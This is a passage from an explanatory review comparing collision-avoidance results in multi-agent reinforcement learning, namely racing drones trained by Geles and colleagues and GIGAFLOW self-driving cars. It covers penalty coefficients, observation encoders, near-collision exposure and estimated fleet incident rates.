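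How the network processes its observations also affected performance. Geles and colleagues' drones use an encoder that accepts any number of opponents in any order. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed list of opponents, the drones flew worse than those trained alone and hit gates more often than other drones. GIGAFLOW's filter for surprising moments is another tested improvement. A designer who sees too many collisions may therefore reduce them more by changing the network or the training data than by raising the penalty.

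Geles and colleagues varied the coefficient that makes the proximity and collision penalties grow with speed. Higher values made the drones safer but slower, as one would expect when avoiding a collision takes time. The value they chose gave an average completion of just over 89 per cent.

The evidence for other conditions is only correlational. Simulation that required little compute made 1.6 billion kilometres of driving feasible, but neither study varied the compute requirement independently. Both studies gave agents their neighbours' accurate positions, and no comparison shows how much collision rates would rise with ordinary cameras.

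Frequent near-collisions in training probably help agents learn to avoid collisions. Hao's robot arm experiment supports penalising near-collisions, though only for one agent. The GIGAFLOW cars had many close encounters in dense traffic, without any proximity term. In both multi-agent studies, the critic learned from crashes to assign low values to positions from which a collision was likely, including the space ahead of a moving opponent. But racing drones also constantly fly close to each other and still crash often, so near-collisions are not sufficient.

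Room to escape may explain part of the difference in collision rates between driving and racing. A car in town traffic can usually brake or wait without losing much, whereas a racing drone has to reach the same narrow gate as its rivals at nearly full speed. The two studies do not isolate this effect, because the cars also trained on 5,000 times as many steps. A direct test would be to train the same cars with the same penalty on progressively narrower roads or at higher speeds.

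Whether a penalty is enough depends on the collision rate people will accept. When a 220-gram racing drone crashes, its owner loses the race. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 15,000 kilometres a year, would have about 50 incidents a year at the self-play rate, and more if driving in real traffic proved harder than driving among copies of the same policy.
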